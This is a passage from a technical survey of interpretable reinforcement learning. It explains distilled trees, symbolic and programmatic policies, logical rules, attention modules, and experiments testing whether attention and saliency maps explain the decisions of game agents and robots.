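The readability of the trees themselves is more doubtful. Hirota and colleagues measure size in parameters and report that the trees use up to 80% fewer than networks. Their counts imply that the distilled planning tree for the ordinary lunar lander has only one comparison and two leaves. But each leaf holds 180 numbers, which make up a linear formula for each of two engine controls at each of ten steps. A person can easily see which leaf the agent is in, but would need a calculator to work out what it will do.

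## How can a policy be written as a formula, a program or a set of rules?

The leaves of Hirota and colleagues' trees hold linear formulas, and in a simple task a few linear formulas can be the whole policy. Kohler and colleagues print such a policy for MountainCar in their comparison of policies distilled into programs. In this game, a car sits in a valley between two hills. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill on the right, so the agent has to rock back and forth to build up momentum. The policy takes the car's position $x$ and velocity $v$ (positive when it moves right) and computes a score for each of three actions:

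$$\begin{aligned}
\text{push left} &= 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575\\
\text{no push} &= -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.630\\
\text{push right} &= -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054
\end{aligned}$$

The agent takes the action with the highest score. If the car is near the bottom of the valley, at −0.5, and moving right at 0.02, the scores are about −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the agent pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the agent pushes left. These two cases suggest a simple strategy of pushing the car in the direction it is already moving. This makes physical sense, since people make a swing go higher in the same way.

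However, both cases come from the same spot. If the car is at 0.3, well up the right-hand slope, and still moving right at 0.02, the scores are 0.25, −0.24 and −0.01. The car pushes left, against its motion. Subtracting the first formula from the third shows that the policy prefers right to left when

$$v > 0.044x + 0.013.$$

This threshold is zero only near $x = -0.3$. At the bottom of the valley it is about −0.009, so a car standing still there gets a push to the right. The simple strategy doesn't cover this case.

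"Push the way the car moves" is therefore an approximate summary of the exact rule, which the policy's nine numbers define. One could test the summary by running the policy for many games and counting how often the two give the same action. The mismatch at 0.3 hardly matters if the car always passes that point at a higher speed. One could also control the car with the summary alone and compare its returns with the policy's.

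### Formulas fitted to a network

To fit a linear policy, a person chooses the shape of the formula and a computer finds the weights. *Symbolic regression* searches for the shape as well. *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Sharan and colleagues, 2022) uses it in DiffSES, which plays video games with formulas.

DiffSES first trains an ordinary neural network on the game. It then takes 2,000 samples of the network's output, along with the positions and velocities of the objects on the screen, and looks for formulas that reproduce the output. Each action has its own formula, whose value is that action's score. DiffSES finds the formulas by *genetic programming*, which keeps a population of 50 formulas, selects the ones that fit best, and makes new ones by altering a symbol or swapping parts between two formulas. It repeats this 300 times.

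The number of possible formulas is enormous. There are over five billion ways to write a formula with four inputs, no constants and only the four arithmetic operations. DiffSES has 64 inputs, because it tracks up to 16 objects with four numbers each, and it also allows comparisons, powers, roots, exponentials and logarithms.

Formulas can closely fit a network's output and still play badly. Suppose the network scores "left" at 1.00 and "right" at 1.02. Formulas that are off by 0.03 might give 1.03 and 0.99, and an agent that takes the higher score will go left instead of right. In another state, where the network's scores are 1 and 3, an error of 0.5 doesn't change the action, but the regression penalizes it far more. VIPER's weights address a similar problem in decision trees.

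Zheng and colleagues fine-tune the formulas to increase the return, one action at a time. The formula for "left", for example, supplies the score for that action while the network still scores the others. The program mutates the formula, adjusts its constants by gradient descent, and moves on to the next action. In one test, the full method reached a reward of 20.2, compared with 12.2 without gradient descent and 6.4 when all the formulas had to change at once without the network's scores.

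The largest tasks were console games played from screen images. The formulas beat their teacher network in AstroRoboSasa (1,256 to 966) and Airstriker (421 to 383), but lost to it in CircusCharlie (3,549 to 4,580) and Seaquest (191 to 208). A person has to supply little more than the list of operators, because DiffSES uses an object detector that learns without labels. The detector sometimes identifies objects oddly. In CircusCharlie, it split a ring of fire into four pieces, and the formula relied on one of them. The formula can still play the game this way, but a reader has to work out what its inputs refer to.

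Zheng and colleagues are cautious about how much a reader can learn from the larger formulas. They say that part of a Pong formula might represent the point where the ball will reach the paddle, much like the landing-point rule for the toy game, but they did not test whether people could find it.

### Formulas written one symbol at a time

*Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (Landajuela, Petersen and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network to write policies as formulas. The network outputs a formula symbol by symbol, much as a language model outputs a sentence. Each finished formula then controls the agent, and training makes the network more likely to write formulas like those that earned high returns.

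Policy-gradient methods are normally designed to raise the average return. But only the best formula will be used, so it doesn't matter if most of them are useless. Landajuela and colleagues therefore use a "risk-seeking" version that learns from the best formulas in each batch.

A robot with several motors needs a formula for each one. If each of two motors has a million candidate formulas, there are a trillion possible pairs. *Anchoring* avoids searching every combination by training an ordinary neural network first, then replacing its outputs with formulas one motor at a time. DiffSES's fine-tuning works in much the same way.

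Across eight benchmark tasks, Landajuela and colleagues' formulas had a better average rank and average normalised return than seven deep reinforcement-learning algorithms. Zheng and colleagues later compared these formulas with DiffSES's on three small tasks with continuous actions, where the formula outputs the force to apply.

| Task | Deep symbolic policy | Return | DiffSES | Return | PPO network |
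|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | $10.03s_3 + 0.45s_4$ | 8,442 | $s_2 + 2s_3 + 3s_4$ | 10,000 | 6,737 |
| MountainCar | $0.02 - \dfrac{0.72}{\log(s_2)}$ | 98.55 | $\dfrac{s_2}{0.175}$ | 99.33 | 94.71 |
| Pendulum | $-7.08s_2 - \dfrac{13.39s_2 + 3.12s_3}{s_1} + 0.27$ | −151.21 | $\dfrac{(3s_2 + 0.618s_3)s_1}{-0.107}$ | −119.05 | −153.85 |

In CartPole, $s_3$ is the pole's angle and $s_4$ is how fast it is tipping, so the first formula mostly pushes the cart the way the pole leans. In MountainCar, $s_2$ is the car's velocity, and DiffSES's formula is exactly the strategy of pushing the car the way it is moving. The other MountainCar formula is just as short but harder to follow. When the car rolls left, the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number, which is undefined, so a reader can't tell what the car does without knowing how the software handles that case.

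The pendulum formulas are harder to understand. A motor has to swing up a pendulum and hold it upright. The inputs $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the cosine and sine of the pendulum's angle from upright, and $s_3$ is its angular velocity. The cosine is positive in the upper half of the circle and negative in the lower half. In DiffSES's formula, this change of sign reverses the push. Near the bottom the motor pushes along with the swing, which adds energy, and near the top it pushes against the lean, which keeps the pendulum balanced. The other formula has the same switch, but it divides by the cosine, so the force becomes huge when the pendulum is close to horizontal. Both formulas are easy to calculate with, but seeing the strategy in them requires some physics and trigonometry. Even with a high average return, a controller like this might get stuck in an endless cycle from some starting positions.

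### A program with blanks to fill in

A formula applies the same calculation in every state, while a program can choose between calculations and use earlier sensor readings. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (PIRL; Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) searches for programs that drive a simulated racing car.

There are too many possible programs to search without guidance, so a person first writes a *sketch*, a grammar that limits the shape of the program. For the racing car, the sketch builds on PID control, a standard engineering technique. A PID controller compares a sensor reading with a target and adds up three terms: the current gap ($P$), the sum of recent gaps ($I$) and the latest change in the gap ($D$). The sketch lets a program switch between several such controllers, but doesn't specify which sensors to use, when to switch or what the numbers should be.

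One program that the search found for the accelerator is

$$3.97P + 0.01I + 48.79D,$$

where the target for the engine speed is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre of the track and 0.40 otherwise. The car has 29 sensors, but this program reads only two of them.

For example, if the car is in the exact centre and the last five engine-speed readings were all 0.40, each gap is 0.04, their sum is 0.20 and the change is zero. The output is about 0.16, so the car speeds up. If the next reading is 0.41, the gap shrinks to 0.03, but the change term contributes −0.49 and the output drops to −0.37. The program therefore reacts mainly to changes in engine speed, and the sum of past gaps has almost no effect.

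To find such programs, Verma and colleagues first train a neural network to drive and record what it does. The search then lists program templates allowed by the sketch, shortest first, and adjusts their numbers until they imitate the network. It takes the candidate that drives best and moves to similar programs that match the network more closely. As in DAgger, the current program also drives laps, which the network labels. The search stops when the reward no longer improves.

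The search needed both the network and the sketch to work well. Without the sketch, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish a race on either training track. The search also failed when it could not use the network's outputs for the program's own laps. Without any network, it found a slow program for the easier track and none for the harder one. The "if" made little difference on the easier track, where a program without conditions lapped in 1:01.60 and the full version in 1:01.56.

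The network was faster on the tracks it had trained on, but it crashed on four others that the programs completed. Verma and colleagues took this as a sign that programs with a well-designed sketch transfer more easily. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs handled sharper turns simply because they drove more slowly, and retrained networks with half the reward for speed.

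| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76% finished) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69% finished) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (all finished) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (all finished) |

The percentages cover only the networks that learned their training track, which were 13 of 30 on G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 on Aalborg. Training the cautious networks was therefore unreliable. Still, Rajabpour and colleagues make a good case that much of the original advantage came from caution rather than from the program's form. On Aalborg and the two tracks tested with it, the networks that succeeded were faster than the program.

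Programs can also store which mode they are in. Rajabpour and colleagues describe a policy for leaving a tight parking space, based on a 2020 example by Inala and colleagues. The policy has a few modes, such as "forward and left" and "back and right", and short conditions for switching between them. For example, it switches to reversing if the car gets within 0.30 of the one in front. A driver would recognise this procedure at once. A decision tree whose only inputs are the current distances can't represent it as directly, because the car may need to go forward or backward from the same position, depending on what it was doing before.

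Loops and memory do not automatically make a program generalise better. In Karel, a grid world with a small robot, LEAPS searched for programs on small grids, and the programs it found solved two of five tasks on a 100 × 100 grid. A simple network with limited observations and a record of its last action solved four. Rajabpour and colleagues suggest testing programs on problems where they should have an advantage, such as those that need a stack or a queue as memory.

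### Trees turned into editable code

INTERPRETER, the method of Kohler and colleagues that produced the edited Atari programs, does not need a sketch. It distills a network into a decision tree and prints the tree as if-else statements in Python. Each test in the tree uses either one feature or the difference between two. A test on "ball height minus paddle height" is oblique, but it is easy to read as a comparison of two positions, so it avoids the main drawback of oblique trees.

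INTERPRETER does this with the standard CART algorithm by adding the difference between each pair of features to the data as an extra column. But 200 features make 19,900 pairs, and for some games the program ran out of memory. INTERPRETER therefore first removes features that never change, such as the horizontal positions of the paddles in Pong. In Seaquest, this reduces the number of features from 172 to 54.

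With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat their networks in six of eight Atari games and came close in the other two. Trees without the differences never came close in these games, regardless of their number of nodes. The programs also matched the networks for two simulated robots, the half-cheetah and the swimmer, but failed to control Walker2d and Hopper. Extracting a program from an already trained network takes a few minutes.

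These experiments also cast some doubt on the benefit of VIPER's weighting of states, which had made the Pong trees smaller in Bastani and colleagues' work. INTERPRETER's trees performed about equally well with and without the weighting. Kohler and colleagues suggest that their oblique tests, their limit on the number of leaves, or inaccurate Q-values may explain why their result differs from the earlier one.

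The edits to the Atari programs were small and needed no retraining. Seaquest's instruction manual tells players to rescue divers, but the game gives no reward for each diver saved, and the agents usually don't bring them to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the top of a 32-node program, which sends the submarine up when a diver's coordinate is above zero. The share of cases in which the program saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. In Pong, they replaced the opponent's height with the ball's height in one of the program's tests. The edited program played as well as before and, unlike the original, kept its performance when the opponent stood still after returning the ball.

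In Tennis, programs with up to 64 nodes could not match the network, perhaps because the player has to use different tactics on each side of the net. Kohler and colleagues extracted one 32-node program for each side and wrote a line of code that picks between them. The combination performed better than a single 64-node program.

Kohler and colleagues say that INTERPRETER needs no human priors. It builds its trees without them, but its inputs for Atari are OCAtari's object lists, which people had to define. If the list for Seaquest left out the oxygen level, for example, no program using it could make the submarine surface when oxygen runs low.

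The farming program shows that imitating a policy exactly doesn't always make it clearer. A human expert's rule for maize gives 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. INTERPRETER reproduced all of the rule's actions in a crop simulator, but its program contains tests such as whether nitrogen minus the number of days since planting is below −39.5. Although an agronomist confirmed that the features it relies on make sense, subtracting days from nitrogen has no obvious meaning, and the original three-date schedule is much easier to read.

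### Rules with variables

INTERPRETER's programs refer to individual objects, such as the first diver on the list. If there are six missiles on the screen, the program needs a separate test for each one it takes into account. First-order logic avoids this by using variables. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from DoorKey, a grid world in which an agent needs a key to open a door:

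`pickup(X) :- key(X), door(Y), samecolor(X, Y).`

The part before `:-` is the action, and the conditions follow it. The rule means that the agent should pick up X if X is a key and there is a door Y of the same colour. It works for any number of keys and doors. A tree with separate inputs for three keys and three doors might need nine comparisons to cover the same cases.

The computer has to search for the right combination of conditions for each action. With 20 possible conditions, there are 1,140 ways to choose three for a single action, and far more once a policy has several rules that affect one another. A person also has to define the vocabulary, including a procedure for deciding when two objects have the same colour or are close together, because learned rules can only use terms that have been defined.

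NUDGE, which Delfosse, Shindo and colleagues published in 2023, uses a neural network to guide this search. It first trains the network on lists of objects, then distills it into first-order rules. Kohler and colleagues write that NUDGE requires carefully designed primitives and was tested on toy problems made for the purpose. It also handles only discrete actions. Delfosse co-wrote this assessment, so it is probably fair.

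Logical rules nevertheless did well in a small user study by the same group. They showed 19 machine-learning practitioners policies for Pong from four systems and asked them to rate how well they could see which inputs mattered, how the policy used them and whether it acted for the right reasons. INTERPRETER received the highest ratings and NUDGE came second, though NUDGE played worse. Such ratings are weaker evidence than a test of whether participants can predict what the agents will do, and people without a background in programming might rank the systems differently.

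Other designs combine rules with a network to handle larger tasks. *Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) joins a reasoning module, an attention module and a policy module. Zheng and colleagues report that this system, if it receives the locations of objects, can solve Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to find keys and climb ladders. BlendRL (Shindo and colleagues, 2025) is another hybrid. Kohler and colleagues expect their readability measures to work for hybrids like this too, though they did not test any.

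*Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (Murari, Veronese and Meli, 2026) uses rules to speed up learning. An agent learns partial rules in easy versions of a task, and these rules then guide a neural network in harder versions. One variant raises the probability of the actions the rules recommend. The other adds a term to the training objective that favours agreement with the rules. In three small worlds, including DoorKey, both variants learned faster than plain PPO and reached higher returns, even when the rules were imperfect.

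Rules like these are deliberately incomplete. For instance, the DoorKey rule does not mention whether the agent is near the key, and its designers attach a confidence level to the rules because they may be wrong. The network supplies what the rules leave out and can override them. A person who reads the rules learns what advice the agent received during training, but can't use them to predict or guarantee its actions.

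### Where language models come in

A language model can put a formula into words for people who would struggle to read it. INSIGHT (Luo et al., 2024) learns policies as polynomials and has a language model explain them. Kohler and colleagues doubt that these explanations come from the polynomials. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about Pong and can give a sensible account of how to play it without interpreting the equation.

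This also complicates the use of language models as judges. In 2024, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis proposed measuring how readable a program is by having a language model explain it. Kohler and colleagues object that this is too slow for large experiments. The model's prior knowledge seems a more serious problem. One could check for it by flipping a sign in the program, so that the paddle moves away from the ball, and seeing whether the explanation changes. Replacing "ball" and "paddle" with neutral names would also help.

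The same checks would be useful for policies that a language model writes itself. Such code may have helpful comments and clear function names, but these only describe what the code is supposed to do. A function called `move_towards_ball` can still move the paddle the wrong way, and a reader who trusts the name will not notice.

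## What does an attention module show about an agent's decisions?

The trees, formulas and rules described so far need readable inputs, which for Atari games mostly come from hand-built lists of objects. An attention module instead works from the raw screen. The agent is still a neural network, but the part that chooses the action gets only a small summary of the image. The module's weights show how much each part of the screen contributed to that summary, and drawing them over the screen produces an *attention map*. Researchers hope that people who can see where the agent got its information can tell why it acted.

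### How the module works

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, trained an agent of this kind on 57 Atari games. It contains an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory, or state, from one step to the next. The LSTM chooses the actions but never receives the image itself. Each step goes as follows:

1. A vision network turns the frame into a grid of 27 × 20 locations with 128 numbers each. Eight of these numbers form the location's *key*, which determines how well it matches a query. The other 120 form its *value*, the information the module can pass on.
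2. The module appends the same 64 numbers to the key and to the value. They encode the location's position and never change.
3. A small network turns the LSTM's state from the previous step into four *queries*. Each has 72 numbers, as many as an extended key.
4. For each query $q$, the module multiplies the query by each location's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score:

$$\tilde{A}_{i,j} = \sum_l q_l K_{i,j,l}$$

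5. A *softmax* turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1 over the grid. These weights are the attention map:

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(\tilde{A}_{i,j})}{\sum_{i',j'} \exp(\tilde{A}_{i',j'})}$$

6. The module averages the values using these weights. The result is the *answer* to the query:

$$a_c = \sum_{i,j} A_{i,j} V_{i,j,c}$$

7. The LSTM receives the four answers, the queries, the last action and the last reward. Its output gives the probabilities of the next action and an estimate of the return.

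A frame contains 100,800 numbers, and the attention module's four answers contain 736 in total. Mott and colleagues call the module a bottleneck because the LSTM gets no other information about the screen. The bottleneck is *soft*, meaning that every location keeps at least a little weight, so the whole agent can learn by gradient descent.

The queries depend only on the LSTM's state, so the agent decides what to look for before the new frame arrives. Mott and colleagues call this *top-down* attention, as opposed to *bottom-up* attention, in which the image alone determines the weights.

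A small example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. A Pong screen has only four locations, and each location's key has three numbers. The first measures how much the location looks like a ball, the second is 1 on the right and 0 on the left, and the third is 1 at the top and 0 at the bottom. The query is (1, 0, 0), so it matches keys by how much their locations look like a ball, regardless of position.

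| Location | Ball-like | Right | Top | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top right (ball) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.81 |
| Bottom left (paddle) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Top left (empty) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Bottom right (empty) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The exponentials of the scores are about 20.1, 2.7, 1 and 1, which add up to 24.8, so the ball's location gets a weight of 20.1/24.8 = 0.81. If we assume for simplicity that the values are the same as the keys, the "right" entry of the answer is 0.81 + 0.04 = 0.85, and the "top" entry is also 0.85. This answer indicates to the LSTM that the ball is in the top right, although the other locations make it slightly less precise.

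Without the position numbers, the LSTM could not locate the ball, because the order of the terms does not change a sum. The real module encodes position with products of waves of different frequencies, such as $\cos(\pi u i/h)\cos(\pi v j/w)$ for row $i$ and column $j$ of a grid with $h$ rows and $w$ columns.

The position numbers also allow queries that ignore content, such as (0, −3, −3), which gives low scores to anything on the right or at the top. The bottom-left location gets 91% of the weight, whatever is there, and the "ball-like" entry of the answer is 0.91, close to the paddle's 1. Mott and colleagues call the content part of a query "what" and the position part "where". They colour a location on the map red if "what" contributes more to its score and blue if "where" does. A query can also combine the two, for example to give high scores to enemies in the top left corner.

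### What the maps seemed to show

The bottleneck did not lower the agent's overall performance much. On a scale where 100% is a human's score, the agent's median score over the 57 games was 407.1%, compared with 284.5% for a deeper network without attention and 45.0% for that network with an LSTM added. But the agent failed badly in a few games, scoring 0.7% in Tennis and 12.3% in Chopper Command, where the deeper network scored 307.4% and 5,885.2%.

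In most games, the maps highlighted the player, the enemies, power-ups and the score. In Ms Pacman and Alien, Mott and colleagues also saw attention move ahead of the player along possible paths through the maze. When it reached a ghost, the agent took another path. In Space Invaders, two spots of attention followed the ship, one on either side, and the agent dodged when a bullet crossed one of them. Mott and colleagues called these spots "trip wires". They saw another trip wire in Breakout, where attention was spread around the ball at first and then narrowed to a line. When the ball crossed the line, the paddle moved towards it.

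The attention maps for the racing game Enduro showed that the queries had different roles. One scanned the horizon for other cars and then tracked them, switching from a mixture of "what" and "where" to mostly "what". Another attended to a fixed area in front of the player's car, and a third mostly followed the player's car and the score.

Atari games are predictable, so an agent might attend to the right things while acting from memory. To test this, Mott and colleagues pasted a fish, one of the enemies in Seaquest, into the frames at a time and place where no fish had appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. The fish was not part of the game itself, so the shot could not destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again.

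They also tested whether the dark parts of the maps mattered. They set every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero and let the agent play four games. Its scores were 88% of the original in Breakout, 89% in Ms Pacman, 98% in Space Invaders and 116% in Seaquest. The margins of error were between 11 and 29 points, so all four results are consistent with no change.

Finally, they removed the top-down queries. One modified agent learned a set of queries that stayed the same at every step. Another had no queries and weighted each location by the size of its key.

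| Game | Top-down queries | Fixed queries | No queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 903.6% | 225.7% | 547.5% |
| Asteroids | 541.1% | 88.0% | 126.4% |
| Berzerk | 1,153.9% | 285.3% | 334.1% |
| Enduro | 274.7% | 274.8% | 274.5% |
| Ms Pacman | 414.3% | 198.4% | 199.6% |
| Seaquest | 28.2% | 1,435.9% | 49.4% |
| Space Invaders | 3,512.8% | 1,798.1% | 2,395.2% |

Mott and colleagues write that performance dropped in six of the seven games, but their scores show a drop in only five, since the three agents tied in Enduro. In Seaquest, the agent with fixed queries did far better. Mott and colleagues attribute this to the regular pattern of the enemies, which leaves little need for sequential decisions. Chance may also have contributed, since the top-down agent scored 28.2% in Seaquest here but 546.5% in the comparison over all 57 games. The ablation is good evidence that top-down queries help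 an agent play, but it doesn't show whether the maps explain the agent's decisions.

### Selecting patches instead of blending them

*Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) used a *hard* bottleneck, which drops most of the image. The agent shrinks the screen to 96 × 96 pixels and cuts it into 529 overlapping patches of 7 × 7. It computes a key and a query from each patch and uses them to compare every patch with every other. The paper describes this as voting, with each patch dividing one vote among all the patches. The agent keeps the ten patches with the most votes.

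The controller, an LSTM with 16 neurons, receives only the positions of those ten patches (20 numbers per frame), not their contents. Picking the top ten has no useful gradient, so Tang and colleagues trained the agent with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variants of the parameters and moves towards the ones that score well. This was feasible because the agent has only 3,667 parameters.

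The agent averaged 914 in a car-racing game that counts as solved at 900, and 1,125 in a Doom scenario that counts as solved at 750. In the racing game, it mostly selected image patches on the edge of the road, and switched to patches on the bends before the car had to turn. When Tang and colleagues added irrelevant black bars to the sides of the screen without retraining the agent, it still scored 900, while a conventional network trained with PPO fell from 865 to 615.

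A hard bottleneck supports a stronger claim than a soft one because, once the agent has picked its ten patches, the rest of the frame cannot affect the action. This would help someone who has to rule out a dependence on, say, a roadside advert. However, the selection depends on all 529 patches, so changing the advert could still change which ten the agent picks. A follow-up, *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025), replaces the square patches with object-like regions, which reduces the number of candidates and gives the agent more information about each.

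Tang and colleagues also found ways to make their agent fail. When they drew a second lane beside the real one, the agent attended to the fake lane and drove there. When they replaced the grass with a video of a cat, it attended to the cat.

The most instructive failure came from an agent that Tang and colleagues trained from scratch with random noise in place of the grass. It selected only patches of noise and never the road, but still averaged a score of 577, or 660 with 20 patches instead of ten. They call this a noise-avoiding policy. Presumably the controller used the positions of the noisy patches to infer where the road was not, and steered by the gap in the noise. Someone looking at the attention map could easily conclude that the agent was ignoring the road.

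### From a map to a reason

Like other heat maps, an attention map doesn't show what the agent did with the information. With the trip wire in Breakout, for example, the agent may have waited for the ball to reach a particular line, as the name suggests, or it may have tracked the ball all the way down and started to move when there was just enough time left. In both cases, attention would be on the ball when the paddle moved. Memory makes the map even harder to interpret, because an LSTM can act on something the agent attended to several steps earlier, which is no longer bright on the map.

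The attention map is also less exact about location than it looks. Mott and colleagues' module attends to locations on the vision network's grid, and the map is stretched over the screen. The filter sizes they give imply that each grid location draws on a square of about 36 × 36 pixels, although neighbouring locations are only 8 pixels apart. The last layer of the vision network is also recurrent, so information can spread by one more location at every step. After about 20 steps, a location on the left of the screen could in principle contain information about an object on the right. Their test of removing the low weights can't detect this, because it shows only that the agent can do without the grid locations with low weights, not that it can do without the parts of the screen beneath them.

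In *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, Pham and Cangelosi (2025) addressed this problem with filters that don't overlap, so each location on the grid covers its own block of pixels. Their network computes a single attention map at this stage, then applies ordinary overlapping filters because agents learn less efficiently without them. They report accurate maps in all 57 Atari games. The position of a bright spot is therefore trustworthy, but later layers can still combine the highlighted information in any way.

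Researchers on language models had a similar dispute, which *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) summarises. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could produce the same predictions. That year, Serrano and Smith also found that removing the most-attended words often changed little, while removing words with low attention sometimes ruined the result. The 2026 paper concludes that researchers have to intervene on the model to find out what matters.

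### Changing the game to test the explanation

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, applied this approach to game-playing agents. They mostly studied *saliency maps*, which researchers make for a trained network, for instance by blurring one part of the screen at a time and measuring how much the output changes. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims that used saliency or attention maps as evidence about agents. Forty of these offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with an experiment to test it. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent in Seaquest had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

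They recommend stating each claim in a standard form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. An experimenter can then change the game to test the prediction. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter edit the game's state, such as an enemy's position. Blurring pixels, by contrast, produces pictures that the game could never show, and a network's response to them may mean little.

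In Breakout, agents often dig a tunnel through the bricks, and the tunnel lights up on saliency maps. Many people took this to mean that the agent aims at tunnels. In their first test, Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall of bricks sideways, tunnel included. If the agent had a general concept of a tunnel, the saliency should have moved with it. Instead, the saliency weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right, and moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern. This is good evidence against a general concept of tunnels, but weaker evidence against aiming, because Atrey and colleagues measured the saliency and not where the agent sent the ball.

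The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score is often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and starting it at 3,000 and counting down. The agent played worse in each case, often because it died early, and how much worse depended on the change. Yet the saliency of the score hardly changed. They conclude that saliency doesn't determine behaviour. A more favourable reading is that the map correctly showed that the agent depended on the score, which most people would not have guessed, but didn't show how.

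The maps did worse in the third test. Over 1,000 frames of Amidar, enemies' distance from the player had no consistent relationship with their saliency, and moving them closer or further away had almost no effect on it. From watching the agent play, the researchers had the impression that enemies became more salient as they approached the player, as one would expect if the agent were watching out for them.

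Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can help find hypotheses but can't confirm them. Their three tests used agents without an attention module, so the results don't directly refute Mott and colleagues' maps. But the survey lists six claims from Mott and colleagues, including those about trip wires and scanning paths, and records no experiment for any of them.

The fish test, which is not on that list, answers part of the criticism, although Mott and colleagues published it before the criticism appeared. They changed what the agent saw, and its behaviour changed as the map suggested it would. Replaying a memorised sequence would not easily explain the second shot. But Mott and colleagues show only one sequence and do not report how often the agent reacted this way. They also edited the picture rather than the game, which Atrey and colleagues would regard as second best. An agent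 without an attention module might also have shot the fish, so the test shows that the agent responds to fish but does not show that the map explains the response.

A stricter test would leave the fish on the screen and set the attention weights around it to zero. If the agent still fired, information about the fish must have reached it by another route. An experimenter could test the trip wires the same way, by placing bullets at different distances from the ship, with and without attention to the supposed wire, and seeing when the ship dodges.

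### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) tested saliency maps against behaviour in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They use "attention" to mean saliency, since their networks have no attention module. They added up each object's saliency over 50 frames, rather than interpreting single frames, and tracked the totals through training.

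In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, two methods that learn Q-functions, ended up with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C or PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played as well as before. Recolouring the score and the wall, which none of the agents relied on, made no difference. The saliency maps therefore revealed a weakness that wasn't visible in the agents' original performance. However, the A2C and PPO agents had about 20% of their saliency on bricks whose colour did not matter to them, so the percentage is not a measure of dependence.

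Beylier and colleagues also built a version of Pong with two balls. In one variant, the second ball had no effect on the reward, but the agents still placed some saliency on it. Each agent was tested in 100 trials in which the paddle could reach only one ball. Agents mostly went for the ball with the higher saliency, and those from this variant still sometimes went for the second ball. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change their preferences. These results suggest that averaged saliency maps can predict which objects an agent will respond to. This claim is more modest and better supported than the stories about aiming and planning that Atrey and colleagues criticised.

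The most detailed recent tests are on robots controlled by *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements of a robot arm. These models usually learn from human demonstrations rather than from reward, so they are only partly comparable to the agents above. They also have attention in many layers, with no single bottleneck that all information must pass through.

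Some of the evidence is encouraging. *VLA-Trace* (2026) finds that two such models attend mainly to the robot and the objects it handles. When the instruction was to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it, attention moved from the stove to the pot at the right time. But these are observations, and the maps would look much the same if attention accompanied the movement without causing it.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the object named in the instruction and another object, so that the named object was no longer where it had been in training. In a model called π0.5, attention from the object's name moved to the object's new position, where it was 6.4 times the average for the image. But the arm usually went to the old position. By the stricter of two counts, it reached for the right object in only 29 of 200 attempts.

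To find out why, Zhang and colleagues blocked one route through the network at a time. The instruction can affect the movement directly, or it can do so through the image, when the parts of the network that process the image take in the object's name and pass on its location. Blocking the route through the image reduced the number of correct reaches from 29 to 0, so the attention on the object did affect the movement. Blocking the direct route raised the number from 29 to 64. The direct route had been pulling the arm towards the place learned in training.

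The second result is more troubling for anyone who relies on attention maps. Correct reaches more than doubled, yet the movement part of the network attended to the object about as much as before. An operator who trusted the robot whenever it attended to the right object would probably have missed most of the failures. The shortcut also did not show in familiar scenes, where the object was in its usual place and both routes led to it. In those scenes, the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked.

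Two other papers also suggest that attention is an unreliable guide to what drives an agent's decisions. The method in *STAR* (2026) steers a robot by altering the network's internal state, yet the attention maps look almost the same afterward. *Beyond Attention Magnitude* (2026) removes the most-attended parts of the image and finds that the effect varies widely between tasks, with the robot doing better in some.

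*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which the attention maps agreed with the robots' behaviour but would mislead a person about whether the model had registered a new instruction. When the instruction asked for a different object, the robots mostly picked up the old one, and attention could stay on the old one too. The model's intermediate predictions of the movement did respond to the new instruction, but the change did not carry through to the final action.

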